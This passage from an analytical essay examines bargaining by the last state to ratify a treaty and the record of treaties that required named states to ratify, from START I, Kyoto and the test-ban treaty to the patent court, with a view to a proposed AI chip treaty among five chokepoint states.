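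The difference matters for the order in which states vote. If one state's ratification makes the others more likely to ratify, supporters should start with the state that others follow, which would usually mean the United States, despite its high hurdle. If the first ratification raised each of the other four states' chances from 80 to 88 percent, the chance that all five ratify would be 0.8 × 0.88⁴, or 48 percent, instead of 33 percent. If a common shock explains the pattern, the order of votes doesn't affect the treaty's chance, although an early vote in any of the five would give the other states' negotiators earlier evidence of whether conditions favored ratification.

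## What can the last state to ratify demand?

The order in which states vote also affects what each of them can ask for. Suppose four of the five chokepoint states have ratified the treaty and South Korea has not. Under an all-must-ratify rule, the treaty can now enter into force only if the National Assembly in Seoul approves it. In the payoff example used earlier, each state gains 8 if all five ratify and nothing otherwise, so the other four would lose a total of 32 if South Korea refused. They would do better to pay Seoul 20, or even 30, than to lose the treaty. South Korea can therefore base its demand on what the treaty is worth to all five states, which may have little to do with the burden of its own obligations.

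Few last ratifiers can demand that much. The state must be pivotal, as every listed state is under this rule, though a threshold rule can keep any one state from being pivotal. Its threat to refuse must be believable, even though South Korea would also lose 8 by refusing. It must lose less from delay than the others do. And the others must have something to offer that matters less to them than the treaty does, such as an export licence or a change in the text.

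Delay would often suit a chipmaking state, because its companies could go on selling without the treaty's limits in the meantime. The five governments also have plenty to bargain over. South Korea might want lasting American permission to equip Korean-owned chip factories in China, and the Netherlands might want Congress to drop the MATCH Act.

### How the gain would be divided

The standard model of such bargaining comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. When one proposes a split, the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. Nothing forces them to agree, but a share is worth less to them the later they receive it. Each player's discount factor measures this loss. With a factor of 0.9, getting 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

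Call the players A and B, with discount factors *a* and *b*. If B refuses A's offer, B can propose in the next round and keep some share *y*, which is worth *b* × *y* today. A therefore offers B exactly that much and keeps *x* = 1 − *by*. The same reasoning applies when B proposes, so *y* = 1 − *ax*. Solving the two equations gives the proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

If both factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent. In the next table, the last ratifier is one player and the other four states together are the second.

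| Last ratifier's factor | Other states' factor | Last ratifier's share if it proposes | Its share if the others propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 21% | 17% |

Patience matters far more than who makes the first offer. In the payoff example, the whole gain is 40. With equal patience, a last ratifier that proposes gets about 21, its own 8 from the treaty plus a side payment of 13. If it is more patient than the other four, it gets 33 and they get less than 2 each. They would still accept, because otherwise they would get nothing.

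Real negotiators would probably not accept such a lopsided split. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning also shaped the outcome, and that players were inclined to refuse unfair offers. A parliament that has already voted for the treaty may be just as reluctant to pay a latecomer. The order of moves also matters less than it seems. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players publicly commit to a minimum share before each round. When such commitments reduce a player's payoff only slightly, the responder has the advantage, so with discount factors of 0.9 the proposer gets 47 percent instead of 53.

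Rubinstein's players also agree in the first round, which governments seldom do. One explanation is that negotiators keep acting while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let each side's payoff during a dispute depend on what both sides do. They found that agreement can come late even when the players are rational and fully informed. Chip export controls fit this model, since each government can tighten or relax its own while talks continue.

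### Why nobody would want to go first

If every state foresees that the last to ratify gets a bonus, none wants to ratify early. If the states are equally patient, the last one gets 21 while the others share 19, or less than 5 each. They would have had 8 each if nobody had held out.

Suppose two states have yet to ratify. The first to do so gets about 4.7 points, and the other gets 21. Each must choose between ratifying now and waiting for its rival to ratify, which game theorists call a war of attrition. By waiting one more round, a state loses about a tenth of 4.7, or half a point, while outlasting its rival gains it about 16 points. Waiting is therefore as good as ratifying if the rival has about a 3 percent chance of ratifying in each round. If each state has that chance of ratifying in each round, it takes more than 15 rounds on average for one of them to ratify, or about four years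 if a round lasts three months.

The same game has other solutions in which one state gives in immediately, perhaps because everyone knows that it is the more impatient. States also have reasons to ratify early that the example leaves out, including credit at home and goodwill in later talks. An early ratifier also keeps its legal veto, because a government can usually withdraw its ratification before a treaty takes effect. The four could therefore threaten to withdraw too, but this is politically difficult because each would have to disown a treaty that its own parliament had just approved.

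### A hostile parliament as an asset

A negotiator's warning that a deal will be refused is easier to believe when someone else would make that decision. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain from limits on what they can agree to, an idea that political scientists now call Schelling's conjecture. A trade minister who says "I would accept this, but my parliament never will" may get a better offer than one who is free to agree. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to make this claim.

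In the earlier example, a South Korean assembly at 3 on the strictness scale limited the treaty to 4 or less, although the other four states would have accepted up to 8. If the government in Seoul also wanted a mild treaty, the other states could not push it above 4, and it would not have to defend that limit itself. But an assembly at 1 ruled out any treaty, so a hostile parliament helps its government only while some agreement can still pass.

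European experience seems to fit the conjecture. Meunier and co-authors argue that the European Union often did well in trade talks with the United States because its internal rules gave its negotiators bargaining power. Koenig and Slapin (2004) suggest that different hurdles to ratification at home may explain why some EU members could determine treaty changes even though every member had a veto. Britain needed a simple majority in one chamber, while Germany needed two-thirds in both.

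The advantage of being constrained at home depends on the other side being freer. Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) models talks in which both negotiators face domestic constraints. If one is tightly constrained and the other only slightly or moderately, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. With incomplete information the result can reverse, and in one equilibrium a delay leaves both worse off. If five governments each blame their own parliament, they may only delay the treaty.

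In theory the United States could use this argument best, since 34 senators can block a treaty. But those senators can also bargain with their own president. To help get New START through the Senate in 2010, the Obama administration committed to spending about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex. *The Ratification Premium* treats such deals as a way for dovish presidents to win over other members of the political elite. The last state to ratify may therefore pass on its own holdouts' demands to other governments, which would struggle to tell which demands were real.

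Elections such as those due in 2028 make this even harder. *In the Shadow of Elections (2023)* models voters who judge candidates by what they would do after the election. In this model, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases may accept worse deals than doves would.

### When only the state itself knows its price

So far, each player has known what the treaty is worth to the others. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that everyone must approve, where each participant's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of approving a proposal that would benefit the group as a whole falls to zero as the number of participants grows.

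An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the treaty produces a pool of 9 per state if everyone joins. Joining costs a state either nothing or 10, with equal probability, and only that state knows which. Five states would have a pool of 45, so the treaty is worth having unless joining costs all five of them 10. But a state with no costs has a reason to claim to need 10, and if all five claim 10, the pool is too small. To give states a reason to be honest, negotiators have to overpay those with no costs, and sometimes the pool is too small for that. The last column shows the best result any voluntary payment scheme could achieve.

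| States | Chance the treaty is worth having | Best chance of agreeing on it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 73% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 38% |

For five states the loss is about nine percentage points. That loss matters, but the proof concerns what happens as the number of states grows without limit, so it implies little about a group this small. If each veto player needs its own compensation, the row for ten is perhaps more relevant, since the five chokepoint states have between 10 and 12 veto players. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The chokepoint states react to much of the same news, so one state's position is evidence of what the others really want, and parliamentary debates make some of their preferences public.

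Private information matters more for timing. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information (1984)*, bargainers who expect larger gains are more impatient and settle sooner, so a long wait is evidence that a bargainer needs the deal less. Bargainers who lose more from delay do worse. A last ratifier therefore has a reason to wait even when it wants the treaty, because a quick vote would reveal how much it wants it.

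### What past holdouts obtained

Ukraine's delay over START I comes close to the model. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving such weapons in four of its republics. The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties alongside the United States, so the treaty needed five ratifications. Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, voted last. In November 1993 it approved the treaty with 13 conditions, under which Ukraine would eliminate only 42 percent of the warheads on its territory.

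Within two months, on 14 January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads, about 1,900 of them, to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and the United States would provide at least $175 million to help with dismantling. In March the United States raised its total aid to $700 million, half of it for economic reform. The Rada dropped its main objections in February and approved membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November. START I took effect on 5 December 1994, the same day Ukraine received written security assurances in Budapest.

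It's hard to credit the ratification rule alone for what Ukraine obtained. Ukraine had the warheads on its soil, although Moscow controlled the launch codes, and it could have refused to give the warheads up even if START I had needed only two ratifications. Washington had also offered the $175 million before the Rada voted. But the fuel deal became final only after the conditional vote, and the extra American money came later still, so holding out probably got Ukraine more. Ukraine received the fuel, while the assurances mostly repeated existing promises to respect its borders, and Russia broke them in 2014. The last state to ratify has little leverage afterward, so it has reason to ask for things that other governments can deliver beforehand.

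Russia was itself a holdout over the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. The treaty's threshold rule named no countries, but it required ratification by industrialised states that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1 percent. When George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, Russia's 17.4 percent became indispensable, because all the other industrialised countries together had only 46.5 percent. If Japan, with 8.5 percent, had also stayed out, the remaining countries, including Russia, would have had 55.4 percent, so only a few small emitters could have stayed out too.

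Both countries soon received concessions. In Bonn that July, governments let Japan count 13 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests towards its target. They set Russia's limit at 17.6 million tonnes, then raised it to 33 million in Marrakesh in November at Russia's request. The timing makes it likely that Russia's position caused the change. The concession was worth less than it sounds, because Russia's emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that it already had more allowances than it could use, and the largest likely buyer had just left.

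Russia still did not ratify for three years. On 21 May 2004 it agreed terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help Moscow's attitude to Kyoto. The lower house approved the treaty in October by 334 votes to 73, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. It is much less clear that holding out won Russia anything here. The EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO, and it obtained a Russian promise to raise domestic gas prices. Russia did not join until 2012. Putin's party also controlled parliament, so he could not blame the delay on hostile legislators. But his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, denounced the treaty in public for months, which made a refusal look possible.

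Sweden's application to join NATO in May 2022 needed the approval of all 30 members, and two delayed it. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorists and to lift restrictions on arms sales. Sweden, Finland and Turkey settled these points in a memorandum in Madrid on 28 June 2022, a week before NATO governments signed the accession protocols. Turkey approved Finland's membership in March 2023 but kept Sweden waiting. Sweden tightened its terrorism law that June, and in July it promised to support Turkey's efforts to join the EU. The Turkish parliament voted in favour on 23 January 2024. On 26 January, once Turkey's ratification was complete, the US State Department approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters and upgrades to Turkey.

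Turkey had asked for the aircraft in October 2021, before Sweden applied, and the Biden administration supported the sale. Members of Congress had blocked it, partly over Turkey's treatment of its neighbours. In February 2023, 29 senators wrote that they would not consider the sale until Turkey had ratified both accessions. Each side was using its veto to press the other to drop its own. The delay in ratification most likely hastened a sale that Congress might otherwise have kept blocking. The delay's effect on Swedish law is more doubtful, because Sweden had already begun the constitutional change required for the new law when it applied to NATO.

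Hungary got much less, although it was the last to ratify, which its government had repeatedly said it wouldn't be. On 23 February 2024 the two prime ministers announced that Hungary would buy four more Gripen fighters from Sweden and extend a support contract for those it already flew. Parliament approved Swedish membership three days later by 188 votes to 6, and Sweden joined on 7 March. Hungary was paying for the jets, and the support contract needed renewing anyway. After Turkey's vote, the allies had also directed most of their pressure at Hungary, so delay was probably harming it more than before.

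The Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the EU, shows that some concessions require little of the other parties. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008. EU leaders then dropped the planned cut in the number of commissioners, so that each country would keep one, and gave Ireland guarantees on tax, military neutrality and abortion. Irish voters approved the treaty in October 2009. The rejection clearly caused the change on commissioners, because the same governments had signed a treaty that included the cut. The guarantees mainly confirmed what the treaty already meant.

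A week after the second Irish vote, the Czech president, Václav Klaus, announced a new condition for signing the Lisbon Treaty, although both chambers of the Czech parliament had approved it months earlier. He wanted an exemption from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, supposedly to prevent property claims by Germans expelled after 1945. In response, EU leaders promised the exemption on 29 October, and Klaus signed on 3 November. The exemption never became law, because a later Czech government dropped the request in 2014.

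### Opponents who have no price

All of these holdouts wanted something that other governments could give. Side payments do not work on a state that opposes the treaty itself. In the payoff example, the other four states gain 32, so they cannot compensate a fifth that would lose more. No payment would resolve some objections. Bush did not ask for a larger forest allowance when he rejected Kyoto, and several of the states holding up the test-ban treaty appear to object similarly. If Trump's hostility to binding AI rules is sincere, a better deal on chip exports would not overcome it, though a different president might not share it.

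A state bargaining for concessions is hard to tell from one that opposes the treaty, since a bargainer gains by looking like an opponent. A specific demand that others can meet suggests bargaining, as does a willingness to keep talking. Governments that misjudge this can waste what they offer. In 1969 Washington planned to use seats on the Geneva disarmament committee to win ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Richardson's *National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee Decision Memorandum 71*. Argentina and Japan both gained seats that year, but Japan did not ratify until 1976 and Argentina did not join until 1995. The United States also intended to press India, which has never signed.

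Threats can move a holdout that payments don't. Italy was slow to ratify the same treaty, and some of its diplomats became more reluctant after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) shows from diplomatic cables that Canada then made uranium supplies conditional on ratification, while American officials hinted that nuclear fuel and export credits were at risk. Italy asked to apply the safeguards agreement without ratifying, and its partners refused. Prime Minister Aldo Moro later said Italy ratified because it needed uranium. Italy resembled the impatient last ratifier in the table, which gets about a fifth of the gain. Washington could press the chokepoint states similarly, but they could also threaten to withhold supplies.

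### Taking away the advantage of going last

Negotiators could try to settle every side deal before signature, when no state is yet the last to ratify and package deals are easier because the text is still open. But the Madrid memorandum was supposed to resolve Turkey's objections before the protocols existed, and Turkey still went on to obtain further promises and the aircraft. Once a state has received what it was promised, it can ask for more unless the others can take back what they gave. It is safer to agree the terms early and deliver on them at ratification or in stages, as Russia did when it exchanged fuel for warheads.

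Governments can also make their ratifications conditional on each other. In November 1992 Russia's parliament approved START I but barred the government from exchanging instruments until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Such a condition protects the first state to vote, but it adds little legal protection when every state must ratify, because no state has to carry out the treaty before the last one ratifies. It can also cause a deadlock if each parliament waits for the others. In Budapest the governments avoided this by handing over Ukraine's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and exchanging the START I instruments on the same day.

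The superpowers had done much the same with the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. Time's *Improving the Atmosphere* reported that Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed their instruments of ratification at almost the same hour in November 1969. Both governments deposited them on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty entered into force, so neither had to trust the other to follow.

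The largest such deposit among allies took seven years to arrange. In July 1968 the European Commission asked the five members of Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, without nuclear weapons to delay ratifying until the community had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then to deposit their ratifications together. The letter is annexed to Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the bill to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments signed the safeguards agreement in April 1973, and United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) records that Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands deposited their ratifications in London on 2 May 1975.

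Acting together kept the five from undercutting one another in the talks with the agency, but it also meant they all had to wait for the slowest parliament. O'Mahoney reports that the German and Dutch parliaments had approved ratification before India's test in May 1974. The Italian Senate did not vote until 23 April 1975, nine days before the joint deposit. The wait did not hold up the treaty for other countries, because it had been in force since 1970. If an AI treaty required every chipmaking state to ratify, a similar delay in one of them would keep it from entering into force for all.

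A joint deposit therefore ensures that no government is the last to ratify, but one parliament would still vote last. The five states could schedule their votes for the same few weeks, although election calendars and Senate procedure would make that difficult. They could also promise that any concession to one state after signature would be open to all five. If Seoul then asked for an exemption for its memory exports, the others could not grant it without allowing comparable exemptions for lithography machines and AI processors, which would cost the treaty most of its force, so their refusal would be more believable. The promise would also prevent them from offering a special guarantee to one worried parliament, as EU leaders did for Ireland.

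## What happened to treaties that named the states that had to ratify?

START I and the Kyoto Protocol both entered into force once the last required state had agreed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the closest precedent for an all-must-ratify rule, has still not entered into force 30 years after governments began signing it. It bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty* lists 35 that have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

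Those 35 ratifications are 80 percent of the 44 required, the same rate as in the hypothetical example of five chokepoint states. If each of the 44 states had an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 1 in 18,000. Each state would have needed a 98.4 percent chance of ratifying for the treaty to have an even chance of entering into force.

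### How 44 states got onto the list

Governments negotiated the treaty from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) shows that delegations paid little attention to entry into force until the last few months. They broadly agreed that the states that mattered were the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and three that had stayed outside it, India, Israel and Pakistan. Most other governments had already given up nuclear weapons, and therefore nuclear tests. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Carlson (2019) counts 35 of the 44 listed states in that position today and concludes that requiring their ratifications achieves little.

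Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, explains the strict rule mainly by governments' fear of giving up testing while a rival stayed free to test. Pakistan was worried about India, and Egypt about Israel. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor, and Johnson thinks Russia wanted to be sure that China would be bound too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed 65 ratifications, from any states. By 1996 it was close to entering into force without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. Koplow reports that the test-ban negotiators wanted to avoid creating the same possibility in their treaty.

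The convention reached its 65th ratification that autumn, weeks after the test ban opened for signature, but without the United States or Russia. The US State Department then used the deadline to press the Senate. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, a spokesman argued that if the United States ratified after 29 April 1997 it would have to abide by decisions made without it, whereas prompt ratification would secure a seat on the convention's executive council. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and Russia ratified in November. Johnson takes this as evidence that a flexible rule can put more pressure than a rigid one on a reluctant state. The convention also restricted non-members' trade in some chemicals, a penalty that a test ban lacks, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification.

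Delegations in Geneva had proposed many alternatives to the list of 44. The next table compares some of them with the ratifications to date.

| Proposal | Who made it | Would today's ratifications meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30, 60 or 65 states | Japan (30), Australia and Indonesia (60), India in August 1996 (65) | Yes, by the end of 2001 |
| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden, 1993 | No: China, Russia and the United States are missing |
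| 95 percent of a list | United States, 1995 | No: on a list of 44 it would take 42, and there are 35 |
| A conference of ratifiers that could waive the list after two years, if the five nuclear powers had ratified | United States, 1995 | No: the same three are missing |
| The five nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, March 1996 | No: only Britain and France have ratified |

The comparison assumes that states would have ratified the same way under another rule. That assumption is fairly safe for the many governments that had already renounced nuclear weapons, but less so for Russia, which had insisted on a strict rule. If it holds, every proposal that required ratification by the five nuclear powers would also have failed. The American waiver would have been useless, because the United States never ratified.

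Carlson mentions only Britain's refusal to support a waiver, but in Johnson's account Russia and China opposed one too. Mexico objected instead to the American condition, calling it "multi-hostage taking" because it gave each of the five nuclear powers a veto over the waiver. Britain was the most outspoken. Its ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the important states joined. Britain planned partly to reassure Pakistan so that it would sign, leaving India alone outside the treaty, which Britain expected India to dislike. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the UN but refused to sign until India did.

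### India's refusal

India had said months before the negotiations ended that it would not join a treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers would never accept. In the first full draft, on 28 May 1996, the chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, nevertheless required ratification by 37 states, including India, that were to host certain stations of the treaty's monitoring network. The clause was meant to tie India to the treaty, but India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network on 26 June.

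Ramaker had also suggested a staged rule on 20 June. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, 75 ratifications would be enough for the treaty to enter into force, although any ratifier could call for a conference, which would need a two-thirds majority to go ahead. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the rule outright. At a meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, replied that India was no longer a colony. Diplomats present told Johnson that the exchange ended any useful discussion.

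Two days later Ramaker presented the list of 44. It consists of the states that were members of the Conference on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and had power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. These criteria looked neutral but covered every state that anyone was worried about. Britain's position was softening at the time. Johnson reports that President Clinton had raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major and that Weston received new instructions by telephone from the G7 summit in Lyon, too late to change the text. Russia may have been bluffing. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that, if the talks failed, the five nuclear powers should sign the treaty among themselves and open it to others. Ramaker apparently never heard of it.

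Ghose had warned that governments which insisted on naming India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". In August India blocked consensus, and Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The United States had dropped its opposition to the list, according to Koplow, hoping that international pressure would eventually persuade everyone to join. Most negotiators expected a delay of no more than a few years.

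India would probably have stayed out of the treaty even without the list. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the new prime minister, reportedly authorised nuclear tests in May 1996, but his government fell after 12 days. India carried out tests two years later, when he was back in office. The list probably had more influence on India's decision to block the text. On 8 August, Ghose offered a rule of any 65 ratifications, apparently without the disarmament timetable, and threatened a veto only if the final rule still required India's ratification.

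### Three decades without entry into force

Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then kept it in committee for two years. Democrats demanded a vote, and in autumn 1999 Republican leaders, who knew they had the numbers to defeat the treaty, scheduled one at about two weeks' notice. On 13 October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

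No president has tried again. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but spent his effort in the Senate on New START. Donald Trump's first administration said it would not ask for a vote, and Joe Biden supported the treaty without pushing it. Koplow notes that some observers expected an American ratification to bring in China and perhaps Israel. That remains untested, and the treaty would still need India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran to ratify.

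Indonesia ratified in February 2012, the last listed state to do so. The count fell in November 2023, when Russia withdrew the ratification it had given in 2000. Russia did so to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, and it remains a signatory. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had threatened its supreme interests. Because the treaty was not in force, the Russian parliament could simply repeal its approval. One of the most important states on the list thus reversed its ratification after 23 years, a possibility that simple models of ratification leave out.

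States outside Annex 2 have continued to ratify. Tonga became the 179th state to do so on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force. Because Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer. In a joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the Annex 2 states.

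The informal halt to testing is also under strain. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests to begin. His energy secretary soon denied any such plan, and the United States had not tested by September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (2026) reported that Russia had also threatened to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August of "reciprocal tests and an arms race". The Russian government blames Washington for the treaty's failure to enter into force, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026).

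Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, its monitoring network already operates, and North Korea is the only country that has exploded a nuclear device this century. States that have ratified the treaty cannot demand inspections on another country's territory until it enters into force. Koplow has proposed a second agreement through which willing states could put the treaty into effect among themselves.

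### A trade agreement that eleven countries rewrote

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in February 2016, gave two states a veto without naming either. For the first two years, it could enter into force only if all twelve ratified. After that, six ratifications would be enough if those countries had produced at least 85 percent of the group's combined GDP in 2013. The United States accounted for about 60 percent and Japan for about 18, so the threshold could not be met without both. No other country could have blocked the agreement alone at that stage, since Canada, the next largest, had less than 7 percent.

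Congress had agreed in 2015 to vote on trade agreements without amending them, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership needed only simple majorities. But both main presidential candidates opposed it in 2016, and Obama never submitted it for a vote. Trump withdrew the American signature on 23 January 2017, three days after Japan became the first country to complete ratification.

The other eleven governments kept most of the text and suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, such as longer protection for some medicines. They signed the new agreement in March 2018, and it needed six ratifications to enter into force. It did so on 30 December 2018, less than two years after the American withdrawal. Brunei, the last of the eleven, joined in July 2023, so requiring all eleven to ratify would have delayed entry into force by another four and a half years.

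When the United States refused, the other states started again without their largest member, although the economists' case for all-must-ratify rules assumes that willing states give up when one refuses. They could do this because lower tariffs between Japan and Canada are worth having whether or not the United States takes part. The new agreement was much smaller, covering about 13 percent of the world economy instead of nearly 40. An AI treaty that lost the United States would lose a larger share of what it was meant to control than the trade agreement did.

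### A patent court and a German lawyer

Twenty-five European Union states signed the Unified Patent Court Agreement in 2013 to create a single court for disputes over European patents. The agreement needed 13 ratifications, including those of Germany, France and the United Kingdom, the three states with the most European patents in force in the year before signature. France ratified in 2014.

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 but ratified the agreement anyway in April 2018, which left Germany as the last of the named states still to ratify. The lower house of the German parliament had passed the necessary law without opposition in March 2017, with only a few dozen members present. A patent lawyer from Düsseldorf then lodged a constitutional complaint, and the Constitutional Court asked the president not to sign the law while it considered the case. In February 2020 the court declared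 the law void because handing judicial power to an international court amounted to a change in the constitution, which required the votes of two-thirds of all members.

The government had more than enough support, and the lower house passed the law again in November 2020 by 570 votes to 73. Two more complaints delayed its signature until the summer of 2021. Nearly all the parties in the German parliament favoured the agreement throughout, so counting them would not have revealed this obstacle.

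Britain withdrew its ratification in July 2020. If the agreement had named the three countries, the others would probably have needed to amend it. Since it only described them, the remaining governments counted Italy, which was next in the patent count and had already ratified, as the third state. They later gave Milan work that the agreement had assigned to London. Germany deposited its ratification in February 2023, once the court was ready to open, and the agreement entered into force on 1 June.

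Annex 2's drafters also chose states by a criterion, but they applied it as of a fixed date and listed the states by name, so a state that closed its last reactor would still be on the list. A chip treaty could require ratification by "the three states whose firms produce the most high-bandwidth memory" instead of naming South Korea, and the list would change if production moved. But governments could argue about which states qualified, and the figures would often come from the chip companies themselves.

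### Short lists that worked

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, needed ratification only by the three governments that negotiated it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. The main domestic obstacle was the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 after President Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests.

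The three governments knew that China and France were pursuing nuclear weapons but left them off the list. Neither has ever joined. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and continued such tests until 1980. France stopped in 1974, the year after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. Johnson argues that by then the treaty had so many members that it had set a standard even for countries outside it. The short list allowed China and France to go on testing in the atmosphere for years, but the three largest testers stopped at once.

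The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by the same three governments and any 40 others. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed it in the US Senate, which approved it in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. The treaty entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. China and France did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. Johnson thinks the treaty would probably never have taken effect if it had listed every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968.

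| Treaty | Whose ratification it required | Main domestic obstacle | Signature to entry into force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Three negotiating states | US Senate | Two months | In force; China and France never joined |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | The same three plus any 40 | US Senate | 20 months | In force; nearly universal |
| Chemical Weapons, 1993 | Any 65 | US Senate, Russian parliament | Four years and three months | In force; both joined within seven months |
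| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states | US Senate; security rivalries; Indian politics | 30 years so far | Not in force; nine states missing |
| Unified Patent Court, 2013 | 13, with the top three patent states | German Constitutional Court; Brexit | Ten years and three months | In force without Britain |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2016 | All 12, or after two years six with 85% of GDP | US presidential politics | Never | Replaced |
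| Its successor, 2018 | Any six of 11 | None serious | Under ten months | In force without the United States |

### How much seven treaties can show

Treaties that required few states, or no particular ones, took effect sooner, but the table can't show that the rule was the reason. Governments may choose strict rules for subjects on which cooperation was already likely to be difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule makes no difference, and that treaties on easy subjects enter into force 90 percent of the time and those on hard subjects 30 percent. If negotiators choose strict rules for four-fifths of the hard treaties and a fifth of an equal number of easy ones, 42 percent of the treaties with strict rules will enter into force, compared with 78 percent of the others, a gap of 36 points that a researcher could easily mistake for an effect of the rule.

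The cases also differ in whether the named states supported the treaty. The Limited Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty named three governments that wanted those treaties and had largely written them. Annex 2 included India, which had already refused to join. A list of 44 supporters might have worked, though slowly, whereas a list of three that included India would have failed. The sample is also small, and four of the seven cases are arms control treaties that the same few governments shaped.

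Comparing the test ban with itself under a different rule avoids the selection problem. The treaty has 179 ratifications but is not in force, and under the chemical weapons treaty's rule it would probably have been in force since about 2001. India and the United States stayed out because of the treaty's subject, but the ratification rule let their absence block it for everyone else. It is harder to judge how much the other states lost. A test ban in force without those two countries or China would mostly have bound governments that were not going to test, though it would have given them inspections and made Russia's exit slower and more awkward.

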